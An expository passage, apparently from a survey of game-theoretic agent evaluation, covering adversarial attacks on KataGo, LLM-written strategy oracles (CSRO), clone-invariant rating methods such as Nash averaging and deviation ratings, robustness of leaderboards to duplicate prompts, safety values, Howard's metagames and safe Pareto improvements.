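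The best-known example is KataGo, a Go program that became superhuman by playing a very large number of games, mostly against current or earlier versions of itself. Those opponents did not expose a weakness that Wang, Gleave and their colleagues found in 2022 by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. In the best-known form of the attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo still had the same basic weakness after training on examples of the attack.

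In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions from the known attack, alternating between training attackers and defenders, and changing the type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

Alternating between attackers and defenders closely resembles PSRO, so this result suggests that growing populations may have the same weakness. After each round of retraining, an evaluator who replayed only the old attacks would have concluded that the defence worked. A fairer test is to freeze the defended program and train a new attacker against it.

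### Oracles that write code

A language model can act as the oracle by writing a program that beats the current mixture of opponents. Hennes and colleagues call their version Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO). In each of a run's 20 rounds, CSRO plays all its programs against each other and computes an equilibrium mixture. It then gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules, the required program format, and either the opponents' source code or a summary of how they play. The model writes a new program, which joins the population.

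There are three variants of the oracle:

- **ZeroShot** accepts the first program that the model writes.
- **LinearRefinement** plays the program against the mixture. If it loses on average, the model sees the result and tries again, up to ten times, and CSRO keeps a rewrite only if the score improves.
- **AlphaEvolve** runs many searches in parallel. The model modifies earlier programs, the search favours those with high scores, and separate subpopulations preserve some variety.

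The main test used the 43 old competition programs for Rock, Paper, Scissors described earlier, in matches of 1,000 throws. CSRO did not train against them. The table shows the average result against the 43 programs and the average loss to the most damaging one:

| Method | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, with summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| LinearRefinement, with summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 |
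| LinearRefinement, with code of the top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| ZeroShot, with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| ZeroShot, with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The difference between 25.2 and 423.2 far exceeds the uncertainty in either figure. The order of the best three CSRO variants is much less certain, because AlphaEvolve's figure has a margin of ±20.3. AlphaEvolve also won less on average than the other variants, so a user who expected weak opponents might prefer another variant.

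A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 can expect to break even against every opponent, so both of its scores would be about zero. PSRO with reinforcement learning did worse than that on both measures. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the equilibrium mixture of a population never loses on average to a member of that population, apart from errors in the estimated payoffs. But it can still lose heavily to a program outside the population, even one written decades ago.

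The programs the model wrote without information about opponents did well on average but lost to one of the 43 by more than 600 points. Information about opponents therefore matters a great deal, but the results do not show which opponents to include. When the model was given source code, LinearRefinement had an exploitability of 37.7 with the top five opponents and 183.2 with only those that had enough weight in the equilibrium. When it was given summaries instead, exploitability was 185.2 with the top five, 137.0 with those that had enough weight, and 31.6 with every opponent.

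Hennes and colleagues also tested CSRO on matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker. The version using AlphaEvolve won 49.3 points on average against three opponents and lost 4.4 to the most damaging one. PSRO with reinforcement learning won 13.3 and lost 58.4 on the same measures. The most damaging opponent always played a near-equilibrium strategy, which does not adapt to exploit mistakes. An opponent trained to beat AlphaEvolve's programs could therefore win much more than 4.4 points.

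Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the language model had probably already learned a lot about these games. One of its best Rock, Paper, Scissors programs combined 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and gave much more weight to those that had recently succeeded. It won 238.3 points on average, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition. Results on famous games may therefore overstate how well the same oracle would find strategies for a new game.

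CSRO builds on LLM-PSRO, which Bachrach and colleagues (2025) demonstrated on checkers in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies in Games*. LLM-PSRO also uses a language model to write code meant to beat the equilibrium mixture, and Bachrach and colleagues report that it produced strong programs within a few rounds. According to Hennes and colleagues, LLM-PSRO samples several programs and keeps the best without iteratively improving them, and its developers compared the programs only with each other. Given the PSRO result above, this is weak evidence that the programs would do well against outside opponents.

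Foundation-model self-play, which Dharna, Lu and Clune presented in 2025, emphasizes variety more. *Quality-Diversity Self-Play*, an earlier paper on the approach, uses language models to write code for competing populations of pursuers and evaders. It looks for strategies that are strong and different from one another, whereas CSRO looks for the strongest reply to one mixture. Variety may help an evaluator find opponents that do badly against the current equilibrium but would matter after it changes. But variety doesn't guarantee good coverage. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Global PSRO reached lower exploitability on the larger games than a method that rewards new policies for being different.

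### Moves that the interface leaves out

Every program in CSRO turns observations into actions. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the program receives both players' previous moves and must return "rock", "paper" or "scissors". In Leduc poker, it must return "fold", "call" or "raise". The model can write a program of any complexity, but no oracle could give that program a way to take a second seat in the game or make a binding promise.

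The oracle, a language model, may read an opponent's source code while it writes a program, but the finished program cannot read that code during the match. So the search cannot produce a program that cooperates only with copies of itself, even though every strategy in the population is a piece of code. These tests also use two-player zero-sum games, in which the players cannot both gain from such a commitment.

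An evaluator can offer a richer interface. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) represents policies as source code that other agents can take into account, with language models as approximate interpreters. With this interface, the search can find program equilibria. An evaluator could similarly add a "spawn" action that creates another agent.

Each added option makes the search harder. Suppose players in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma get a third option in every round, and each can see when the other uses it. A player then needs a move for 29,524 possible sequences of the other's moves instead of 1,023. The number of deterministic strategies, which had 308 digits, now has 14,087. No oracle tries them all, but a learner that starts with random moves is also less likely to find a useful sequence. It would make any particular sequence of ten moves once in 59,049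 matches on average, compared with once in 1,024 before. With the same training budget, failure to find a profitable strategy is even weaker evidence that none exists.

A language model may find a new option sooner, because the prompt can describe it. The evaluator then depends on how well the model understands the description.

Agents that create other agents can also enlarge the payoff table if each new agent counts as a player. With 20 strategies per player, the table grows from 400 combinations for two players to 160,000 for four. The evaluator can avoid this by treating all the agents that one player creates as part of that player's strategy. The table then stays at 400 combinations, but each match involves more agents, and the oracle has to find a rule for the whole team. This also suits cases where one principal controls every agent on a team.

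Most of the old match results remain useful, because payoffs stay the same if neither strategy uses the new option and its presence changes nothing else. But the evaluator has to decide what an old program does when its opponent uses an option that didn't exist when the program was written. The old equilibria also need new tests, because a player may now gain by switching to a strategy that uses the option.

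A search for one player's gains can also miss commitments that benefit the players only if both make them. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defection and the matching program score equally well against a defector, so whether the double oracle algorithm finds mutual cooperation depends on how it breaks ties, which the evaluator may never have considered.

The evaluator can test commitments in pairs to avoid relying on luck. With 100 candidate commitments for each player, this requires 10,000 tests, compared with 200 when only one player changes at a time. Asking a language model to propose matching pairs would reduce the number of tests, but the search would miss any pair the model didn't propose.

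The evaluator also has to repeat the search with and without each option to find out which one changed the result. Three options, such as spawning, binding promises and reading the other side's code, give eight versions of the game. With 20 programs per search and up to ten rewrites of each, LinearRefinement needs at most 220 language-model calls per version when it shows source code to the model, or 1,760 for all eight. If a language model chooses each throw itself, a single match of Rock, Paper, Scissors takes 1,000 calls. If the agents under test work that way, most of the calls will come from playing the matches.

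## Do ratings that ignore duplicates solve the problem?

As people or search procedures add strategies to a pool, some of the additions will play exactly like strategies that are already there. An average over the pool then gives those strategies extra weight. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, each move averages 0 against a pool with one of each. A second rock changes the averages:

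| | Rock | Second rock | Paper | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Second rock** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Adding a copy of rock to rock-paper-scissors can make paper look best and scissors worst, although the game still has the same three moves. Researchers have proposed clone-invariant rating methods, which avoid this because adding an exact copy of a strategy leaves the ratings unchanged.

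### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player i a rating rᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A 100-point Elo lead therefore means a 64% chance of winning. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle only when each player's total predicted wins against all its opponents equal its total actual wins. So Elo depends on a total over the pool, as an average does, and duplicates change that total.

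In one of their examples, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time, so all three have the same Elo rating. When the researchers add a second copy of C, A's rating falls by 63 points and B's rises by the same amount. (Solving their condition exactly gives about 72.) The new ratings imply that B beats A about two times in three, although A wins 90% of their games.

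Copies can also distort Elo when there is no such cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each, Elo predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many close matches against B bring the ratings of A and C closer together.

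Evaluators still use this family of methods for language models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) rates seven models with Bradley-Terry, the statistical model behind Elo, and estimates the uncertainty with the bootstrap. The bootstrap estimate shows how much the ratings depend on luck in the recorded games, but not how much they depend on which models are in the pool.

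### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium instead of counting them equally. It has four steps:

1. Convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for an even match and positive for the favourite.
2. Treat the table of log-odds as a zero-sum meta-game in which two players each choose an agent and may randomise.
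3. Find the Nash equilibrium. If there are several, use the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

The payoffs in the four-entry table can serve as log-odds if we suppose each move wins 73% of the time against the move it beats. Let r be the total probability of the two rocks, p that of paper and s that of scissors. Against this mixture, each rock has an expected payoff of s − p, paper has r − s and scissors has p − r. In equilibrium none of these can be positive, so r, p and s must all be 1/3. The equilibrium can divide the rocks' third between them in any way, and the most even division gives each 1/6. Every entry then has a rating of 0, as the original three did before the second rock was added.

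The same argument works for other games with a single equilibrium. A copy gets the same results as the original, so dividing probability between them doesn't change any agent's rating.

Balduzzi and colleagues state the result without requiring a unique equilibrium, but it can fail when agents tie. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, while C loses to A by 1 and to B by 3. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. The most even mixture, half A and half B, gives C a rating of −2. If we add a copy of B, the most even mixture gives A and the two Bs a third each, and C's rating drops to −2.33.

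### α-Rank

Nash averaging covers only two-player zero-sum games. In games with more players or general payoffs, Nash equilibria are hard to compute and there may be many of them. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) is designed to work in these games too, and it simulates evolution instead of looking for an equilibrium.

For a symmetric two-player game, it starts with a population of m individuals who all use the same strategy. Occasionally one of them switches to another strategy, chosen at random. If the newcomer earns d more per match than the individuals around it, its strategy takes over the whole population with probability

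(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)),

or 1/m if d is zero. The number α sets how strongly evolution favours higher payoffs. The analyst raises it until the ranking stops changing, and then scores each strategy by the share of time that the population spends using it. With several players, each has its own population.

Under α-Rank, the population spends a third of its time on each move in ordinary Rock, Paper, Scissors. With a second rock and a large α, two of the three possible newcomers to a population of scissors are rocks, so rocks replace scissors twice as fast. The population then spends 40% of its time on paper, 20% on scissors and 20% on each rock. α-Rank handles cycles and many players, but it isn't clone invariant, because the second rock puts paper in first place, as it does in a plain average.

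### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging is hard to extend to general-sum games because their equilibria can give the players very different payoffs, and a duplicate can change which equilibrium the method selects. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game of Chicken. Each player gets 0 if both give way and −12 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1.

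The game has two equilibria in which one player always dares and the other always gives way, and a third in which each gives way with probability 11/12. The third has the highest entropy, so the selection rule picks it. But if both players get a second copy of "dare", a player who always dares can randomise between the copies. This raises the combined entropy of each of the first two equilibria to 0.693, just above the third's 0.689. The rule now picks one of the first two, although neither player can do anything new.

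*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a different concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This can be described with a mediator who draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a known distribution. Before the draw, each player either agrees to use whatever strategy the mediator assigns or opts out and picks one fixed strategy. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by opting out alone.

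In Chicken, the mediator could toss a coin to decide who gives way. Each player then averages 0. A player who opts out and always gives way averages −0.5, and one who always dares averages −5.5.

A strategy's deviation rating is the average gain from opting out in order to use it:

rating of s′ = average of [u(s′, others' assigned strategies) − u(all assigned strategies)].

This gain is never above zero, because no player benefits from opting out of an equilibrium. To choose among the many possible distributions, Marris and colleagues first minimize the largest gain from any deviation. They fix the ratings of the strategies that keep that gain from going lower, then repeat this for the remaining strategies. Each step is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

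In Chicken this procedure selects the coin toss, so giving way has a rating of −0.5 and daring −5.5. A second copy of "dare" adds another way to opt out, also with a gain of −5.5. The mediator can assign either copy without changing anyone's payoff, so the ratings stay the same. This argument doesn't depend on the number of players or on their payoffs adding up to zero, so clone invariance extends to all finite games. It also holds when there are ties. In the example with A, B and C, C's deviation rating is −3 with or without the copy of B.

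The method also ignores new strategies that are exact mixtures of old ones. Marris and colleagues generated populations of such mixtures for a general-sum variant of Rock, Paper, Scissors. By changing which mixtures were common, they could make a plain average favour any of the three moves, but the deviation ratings stayed equal as long as the population contained the full cycle.

### Duplicate prompts in language-model rankings

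Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena let users submit prompts and compare two models' answers, then convert the results into Elo-style ratings. Anyone can submit similar prompts many times, so duplicate prompts can affect the rankings even if nobody copies a model.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 17 models and 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. They added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Under Elo, the model started in first place but had dropped well down the ranking after 250 copies. Under the equilibrium ratings that Liu and colleagues proposed, it stayed first with 500. The judge may have favoured its own answers, so its first place is weak evidence of quality. But all the rating methods used the same judgments, so this bias doesn't explain why the copies lowered its rank under Elo and not under the equilibrium ratings.

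Their method treats the evaluation as a three-player game. Two players choose models, and the third chooses a prompt and earns more when the two models' answers differ in quality. To select an equilibrium, they replace ordinary entropy with a version that counts identical strategies as one. A model's rating is what a player would gain by switching to it. In the game of Chicken, this method still selects the balanced equilibrium when the "dare" strategy is duplicated.

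Liu and colleagues also simulated developers who repeatedly released models designed to top the ranking. With Elo ratings, the new models increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common in the initial prompts. With equilibrium ratings, they kept improving across several skills, because the equilibrium gave more weight to prompts that distinguished the leading models.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, with two players choosing models and a third choosing a task that separates them. Elo and the plain average gave nearly identical ratings. Deviation ratings put four models in a tie for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each did especially well on a different task, for example Claude on generating code and Gemini on summarising. The tie reasonably describes four models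 with different strengths, but it doesn't help someone choose one for a particular job.

Ignoring duplicates can also throw away useful information. If half the opponents an agent will meet play rock, paper's average of 0.25 in the four-entry pool is a correct forecast. Similarly, many users may submit the same kind of prompt because they need that kind of help. Lanctot and colleagues object to ignoring duplicate tasks because evaluators then can't give important tasks more weight. They prefer voting methods that ignore duplicate agents but count every task. Ratings that ignore duplicates are more useful when the mix of opponents is arbitrary, or when someone may have manipulated it.

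### Copies that are not exact

An agent that can write code can easily produce a copy that plays slightly differently. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, call the usual guarantees "very brittle" because they fail if a copy differs at all from the original. However, when Liu and colleagues added up to 1,000 unfavourable prompts whose payoffs differed from the originals by at most 0.01, their equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while the Elo rankings became increasingly skewed.

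Both findings make sense in a zero-sum game. If the game has a single equilibrium, a nearly exact copy can change the Nash averages only slightly, but if it has several, a tiny difference can select one of them. In the example where A and B tie, suppose the new copy of B beats A by 0.01. A then drops out of the equilibrium, and C's rating falls from −2 to −3.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested how near-copies affect methods that choose which agents to compare next. The researchers started with eight simulated agents and added eight near-copies, each ranked directly above or below its original on every task. Errors in the estimated rankings generally increased.

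Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest making similar items share weight according to the distance between them, so that a near-copy takes weight mainly from the items closest to it. They developed this method for benchmark tasks, and the evaluator must supply the distance measure. Choosing one for agents is difficult because programs that differ by one line of code can behave very differently, while programs that share no code can play identically.

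Distances based on match results have a different problem, because two agents can score the same against one pool and differently against another. The forgiving agent described at the start, which cooperates whenever its opponent apologises, gets the same scores as tit-for-tat if nobody in the pool uses the chat. A clone-invariant method would then treat the two as copies and give them the same rating. But against the apologising defector, tit-for-tat scores 9 points and the forgiving agent scores 0.

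### Extra players and new strategies

Clone invariance covers copies in the list from which each player chooses one strategy, but not copies that take part in the same match. Listing a bidding program twice does not change any deviation rating, but the bidder who registered under two names in the same auction gained 10 instead of 5. To rate that option, the evaluator has to simulate auctions in which one bidder controls two identities.

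Clone-invariant ratings only partly solve the problem of colluding tournament entries. The first helper is a new strategy and can change everyone's rating, though adding identical copies of it would have no further effect.

A single new strategy can even reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose A beats B by 1, and an evaluator then adds C, which beats A by 3 and B by 1:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating without C | Rating with C |
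|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **C** | 3 | 1 | 0 | not in the pool | 0 |

Nash averaging and deviation ratings both give these numbers. Without C, the equilibrium uses only A, so B's rating is its result against A. With C, the equilibrium uses only C, and B moves ahead of A because it loses to C by less. Listing A and B a thousand times each would not change either rating. If C depends on something the test doesn't allow, such as creating a second agent during the match, A will stay in first place even if the method ignores every duplicate.

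## Which conclusions hold when the strategy space has no known limit?

Some conclusions hold even against strategies that nobody has thought of. In the best-known example, John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. One player has a mixed strategy that earns at least that value on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that limits the first player's average payoff to that value.

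In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player shows each side half the time, it averages 0 against either choice. The opponent might choose a side by training a neural network, asking a thousand sub-agents or rewriting its own code, but it still has to show heads or tails, so the first player averages 0.

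The same argument works for any finite game of this kind. A strategy that earns at least the game's value against each of the opponent's actions also does so against every way of choosing among them. An evaluator can therefore verify the guarantee by checking each action, without having to list the possible opponents. In a game with several moves, such as poker, each "action" is a complete plan for the game, so the check takes far more computation.

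The guarantee has four conditions:

- The opponent has no actions beyond those in the analysis.
- The payoffs are the same as in the analysis.
- Nobody else joins the game.
- The opponent cannot predict or influence the player's random choices.

Suppose the last condition fails in matching pennies because the agent uses a random-number generator and the opponent can read the generator's seed, the number that determines all its later output. The opponent then wins every round, and the agent averages −1 instead of 0. The rest of the agent's code would not help the opponent, because it shows only that each side is equally likely. If the opponent predicts correctly with probability q, the agent averages 1 − 2q, so at 60% accuracy the agent loses 0.2 points a round on average. Copying the agent can cause the same problem, because two copies that start from the same seed show the same sides, and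 an opponent can use its match against one to predict the other.

### What a player can secure in general-sum games

The safety value still holds in general-sum games under the same four conditions. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma it remains 1, so as long as a player can still simply defect, adding commitments, delegates or programs that read code cannot produce an equilibrium in which that player averages less than 1. The safety value is also the lower limit on payoffs in the commitment folk theorem.

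In the duopoly, the safety value is 0 because a rival that produces 12 units drives the price to zero. Predicted profits for that market ranged from 9 to 18 per firm, so a guarantee of 0 is little help in predicting the outcome. An evaluator can get a more useful bound by assuming that the rival never produces more than 6 units, in which case a firm that produces 3 earns at least 9. That assumption seems safe in the base game, where producing more than 6 never raises the rival's own profit. But a rival that can make commitments may threaten to produce more than 6, and if it carries out the threat, the firm that produces 3 earns less than 9.

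With several opponents, the guarantee also depends on whether they can coordinate. Suppose an agent chooses left or right while each of two opponents chooses 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 point unless it chooses left when both opponents choose 0, or right when both choose 1. If the opponents choose independently, the worst they can do to the agent is each toss a coin, and the agent can still average 0.75. If one principal controls both, it can toss a single coin and have them choose the same number, which reduces the agent's average to 0.5. An evaluator should therefore calculate a safety value as if one opponent controlled all the other seats.

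### Howard's chains of responses

A safety value rules out some outcomes but does not show which of the others are stable. In 1971, Nigel Howard proposed a way to find stable outcomes when players can respond to each other's strategies, although this might seem to require an endless list of responses to responses. Marinoff's *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma* works through the first two levels of this "metagame".

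At the first level, player 1 chooses a rule for responding to player 2's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four rules: always cooperate, match player 2, do the opposite, or always defect. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because defecting is player 1's best response to either move.

At the second level, player 2 chooses a rule for responding to player 1's rule. With two possible moves against each of the four rules, player 2 has 2⁴ = 16 rules. One of them is to cooperate only if player 1 matches:

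| Player 1's rule | Player 2's move | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Match | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Player 1 does best by matching, and Player 2 can't do better against any of the four rules by changing its move, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

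A third level would let player 1 choose one of four rules in response to each of player 2's 16, giving about 4.3 billion combinations, but it would add no new equilibrium outcomes. Howard proved that a chain of responses of any length has the same equilibrium outcomes as a chain that names each player at most once. An analyst can therefore stop after two levels in a two-player game and after n levels in an n-player game.

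We can check this for two players. Suppose the chain ends with player 1 replying to player 2's actual move. Player 2 can secure the most that any of its moves earns against player 1's most damaging reply. Player 1 can secure what its best reply earns against player 2's most damaging move. From the second level on, an outcome is stable exactly when each player gets at least the amount it can secure. Adding another layer of rules changes neither amount, because the chain still ends with player 1 replying to player 2's actual move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both amounts are 1, and only mutual cooperation and mutual defection give both players at least that much.

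Howard's result covers any number of responses, but only to the original actions. If a player can also create a second agent or make a payment, the analyst must recalculate both amounts. The order of responses can also matter. In matching pennies, the player who replies to the other's actual move always wins, so the winner depends on who replies. Howard used deterministic responses, and *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) restates his method with probabilities. Bastianello and Ismail point out that Howard's metagames let only one player at a time condition on the other, which avoids the contradictory commitments described earlier.

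The method also doesn't determine which equilibrium players should choose. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, calls his solution descriptive, not normative. Marinoff doubts that learning about it would make people cooperate, because a player who expects the other side to be persuaded has a reason to defect. To test this, Marinoff proposes an experiment with 300 pairs of people, some of whom would hear a lecture on metagames before playing.

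### Improvements that require no prediction

Sometimes an evaluator can show that one arrangement is better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate this with two countries that both want a stretch of desert containing oil. Each country appoints a delegate, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the territory:

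| | Army, demand | Army, no demand | No army, demand | No army, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, no demand** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, no demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is always better than not having one, so both delegates will raise armies. They may then go to war, which reduces each country's payoff by 3. Nobody knows how likely war is, because the game between two armed countries has several equilibria.

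The countries can instead tell their delegates not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. Each instruction takes effect only if the other country gives the same one. The delegates now face the same four payoffs as two armed countries, so they should make the same demands as before. The real results are:

| Delegates' demands | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the new instructions |
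|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country is ever worse off, and each gains 4 whenever there would have been a war, so the new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement. An ordinary agreement to take 1 each would not be safe, because a country that would otherwise have received 2 would be worse off.

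The argument assumes that the delegates ignore strictly dominated strategies (those that always earn less than some alternative) and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally for games that may match in more than one way, as symmetric games do. Neither assumption gives a probability of war. To get one, we can also assume the symmetric equilibrium, in which each armed country demands a quarter of the time. War then breaks out with probability 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

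*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to anyone who has to choose between two sets of rules. Suppose an organiser can let two people play Chicken or pay them $5 each. If neither could earn more than $5 in Chicken, the organiser doesn't need to predict how they would play to know that paying them is at least as good for both.

### Gains from an action that nobody would choose

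The possible improvements depend on which actions are available, including actions that no player would choose. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving always gives her a higher payoff. But it produces a total payoff of 8, while the other outcomes produce at most 6.

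The players can agree to play Chicken with words first, by writing "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper. The slips then determine what they really do and what they pay each other. If only player 1 writes "dare", for instance, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays her 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. The full agreement works like this:

| Slips | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
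|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Neither dares | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game on paper has the same structure as ordinary Chicken, and the players have no reason to write anything different from what they would have done.

Without the option to concede, payments between the two players can't achieve this, because every outcome except a crash already produces the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The players write their slips as before but agree never to crash for real. In advance, they sell a security that pays its holder 24 points if both write "dare", which is the amount they save by avoiding the crash. In the mixed equilibrium each dares with probability 1/6, so a buyer who expects that equilibrium should pay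 up to 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. The players keep the price whatever they write. The buyer must be unable to influence the game, and the players must not make commitments that raise the price before they sell.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements of the written kind much more common, but it also tended to make them harder to agree on, because payments give the players more ways to divide the gains.

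### Why agents might refuse a safe improvement

Agents may refuse an arrangement even if it improves on the default. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three reasons. The first two are fears that others will demand more once conflict is less harmful, either while taking part in the arrangement or after opting out of it. The third is that agents may insist on different improvements, which recreates the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid.

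One proposed remedy is for each agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) presents programs that bargain exactly as they otherwise would, then move to a better outcome if their demands clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents prefer to use such programs under certain assumptions, including that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. This verification assumption is hard to meet for agents built on language models.

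Another problem is that the improvement is safe only relative to an assumed default. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the delegates cannot make further commitments or delegate again. If one country could bind its delegate to invade and show this to the other side first, the other side would back down and the country that committed would get a payoff of 2. That country might then refuse the new instructions, because accepting them could leave it with less.

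An action missing from the table can also invalidate the result. Suppose the armed delegates could have agreed on a joint oil company worth 3 to each country, but the table omits this option. Instructions that restrict them to demanding or not demanding would then leave both countries worse off. With a safe improvement, the evaluator doesn't have to predict which equilibrium the delegates will reach, but still needs a complete list of the actions that matter.

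### When an infinite set of strategies is manageable

A strategy space can have known limits and still contain infinitely many strategies, as when a bidder can choose any shading factor between 0 and 1. In 2021, Adam, Horčík, Kasl and Kroupa proved that the double oracle algorithm converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous. For strategies described by numbers, "compact" means that the allowed numbers stay within fixed bounds and include the end points. "Continuous" means that a small enough change in strategy changes payoffs only slightly. The algorithm then reaches any chosen precision after finitely many rounds, provided its oracles find exact best responses.

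The integer game fails the first condition because its numbers have no upper bound. A game with bounded numbers can still fail the second. Suppose two players each name a number from 0 to 1 and the higher number wins, except that 1 loses to every other number. A search that starts at 0.5 might continue with 0.75, 0.875 and so on without ever finishing. Payoffs in auctions jump in a similar way, because a bidder who offers slightly more than a rival wins the whole item.

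Mathematicians extending work by Hanneke, Livni and Moran have identified when the zero-sum guarantee can fail in games that end only in a win or a loss. Such a game and all the smaller games made by removing strategies from it have values if and only if none of them has the structure of the integer game.

When payoffs change smoothly, an evaluator can bound the regret from untested strategies. Suppose a strategy is a number between 0 and 1, and changing it by any amount changes the player's payoff by at most twice that amount. If the evaluator tests 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, every possible strategy is within 0.05 of a tested one. An untested strategy can therefore earn at most 0.1 more than the best tested one.

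The number of tests grows quickly. A strategy with ten such numbers would need 11¹⁰ tests, or about 26 billion. Programs usually have no such bound, because changing one character can reverse every move.

### Best responses that no program can compute

Sometimes a best response exists but no computer program can carry it out. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, study players who repeat a game forever and care about their long-run average payoff. They show that some program has no computable best response whenever a player can earn more than its opponent could hold it to with a fixed move. This condition holds in almost every such game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

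Roughly, the strategy in the proof treats some of its opponent's moves as answers to questions of the form "Does program number n output 0 or something else when given n as input?" Meanwhile, it runs these programs for longer and longer. If a program stops and its output shows that the opponent's answer was wrong, the strategy punishes the opponent. If a program never stops, either answer is acceptable.

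The best response is to answer every question acceptably. A suitable list of answers exists, but no program can produce all of it, for reasons similar to why no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. So any opponent that is a program eventually gives a wrong answer and earns less than the best possible payoff. Approximation does not always help, since Fortnow and Whang had earlier found a fast program for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against which no computable response ever becomes nearly optimal.

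Rock, Paper, Scissors is an exception to the result, because a player who can compute a program's next throw can beat it every time.

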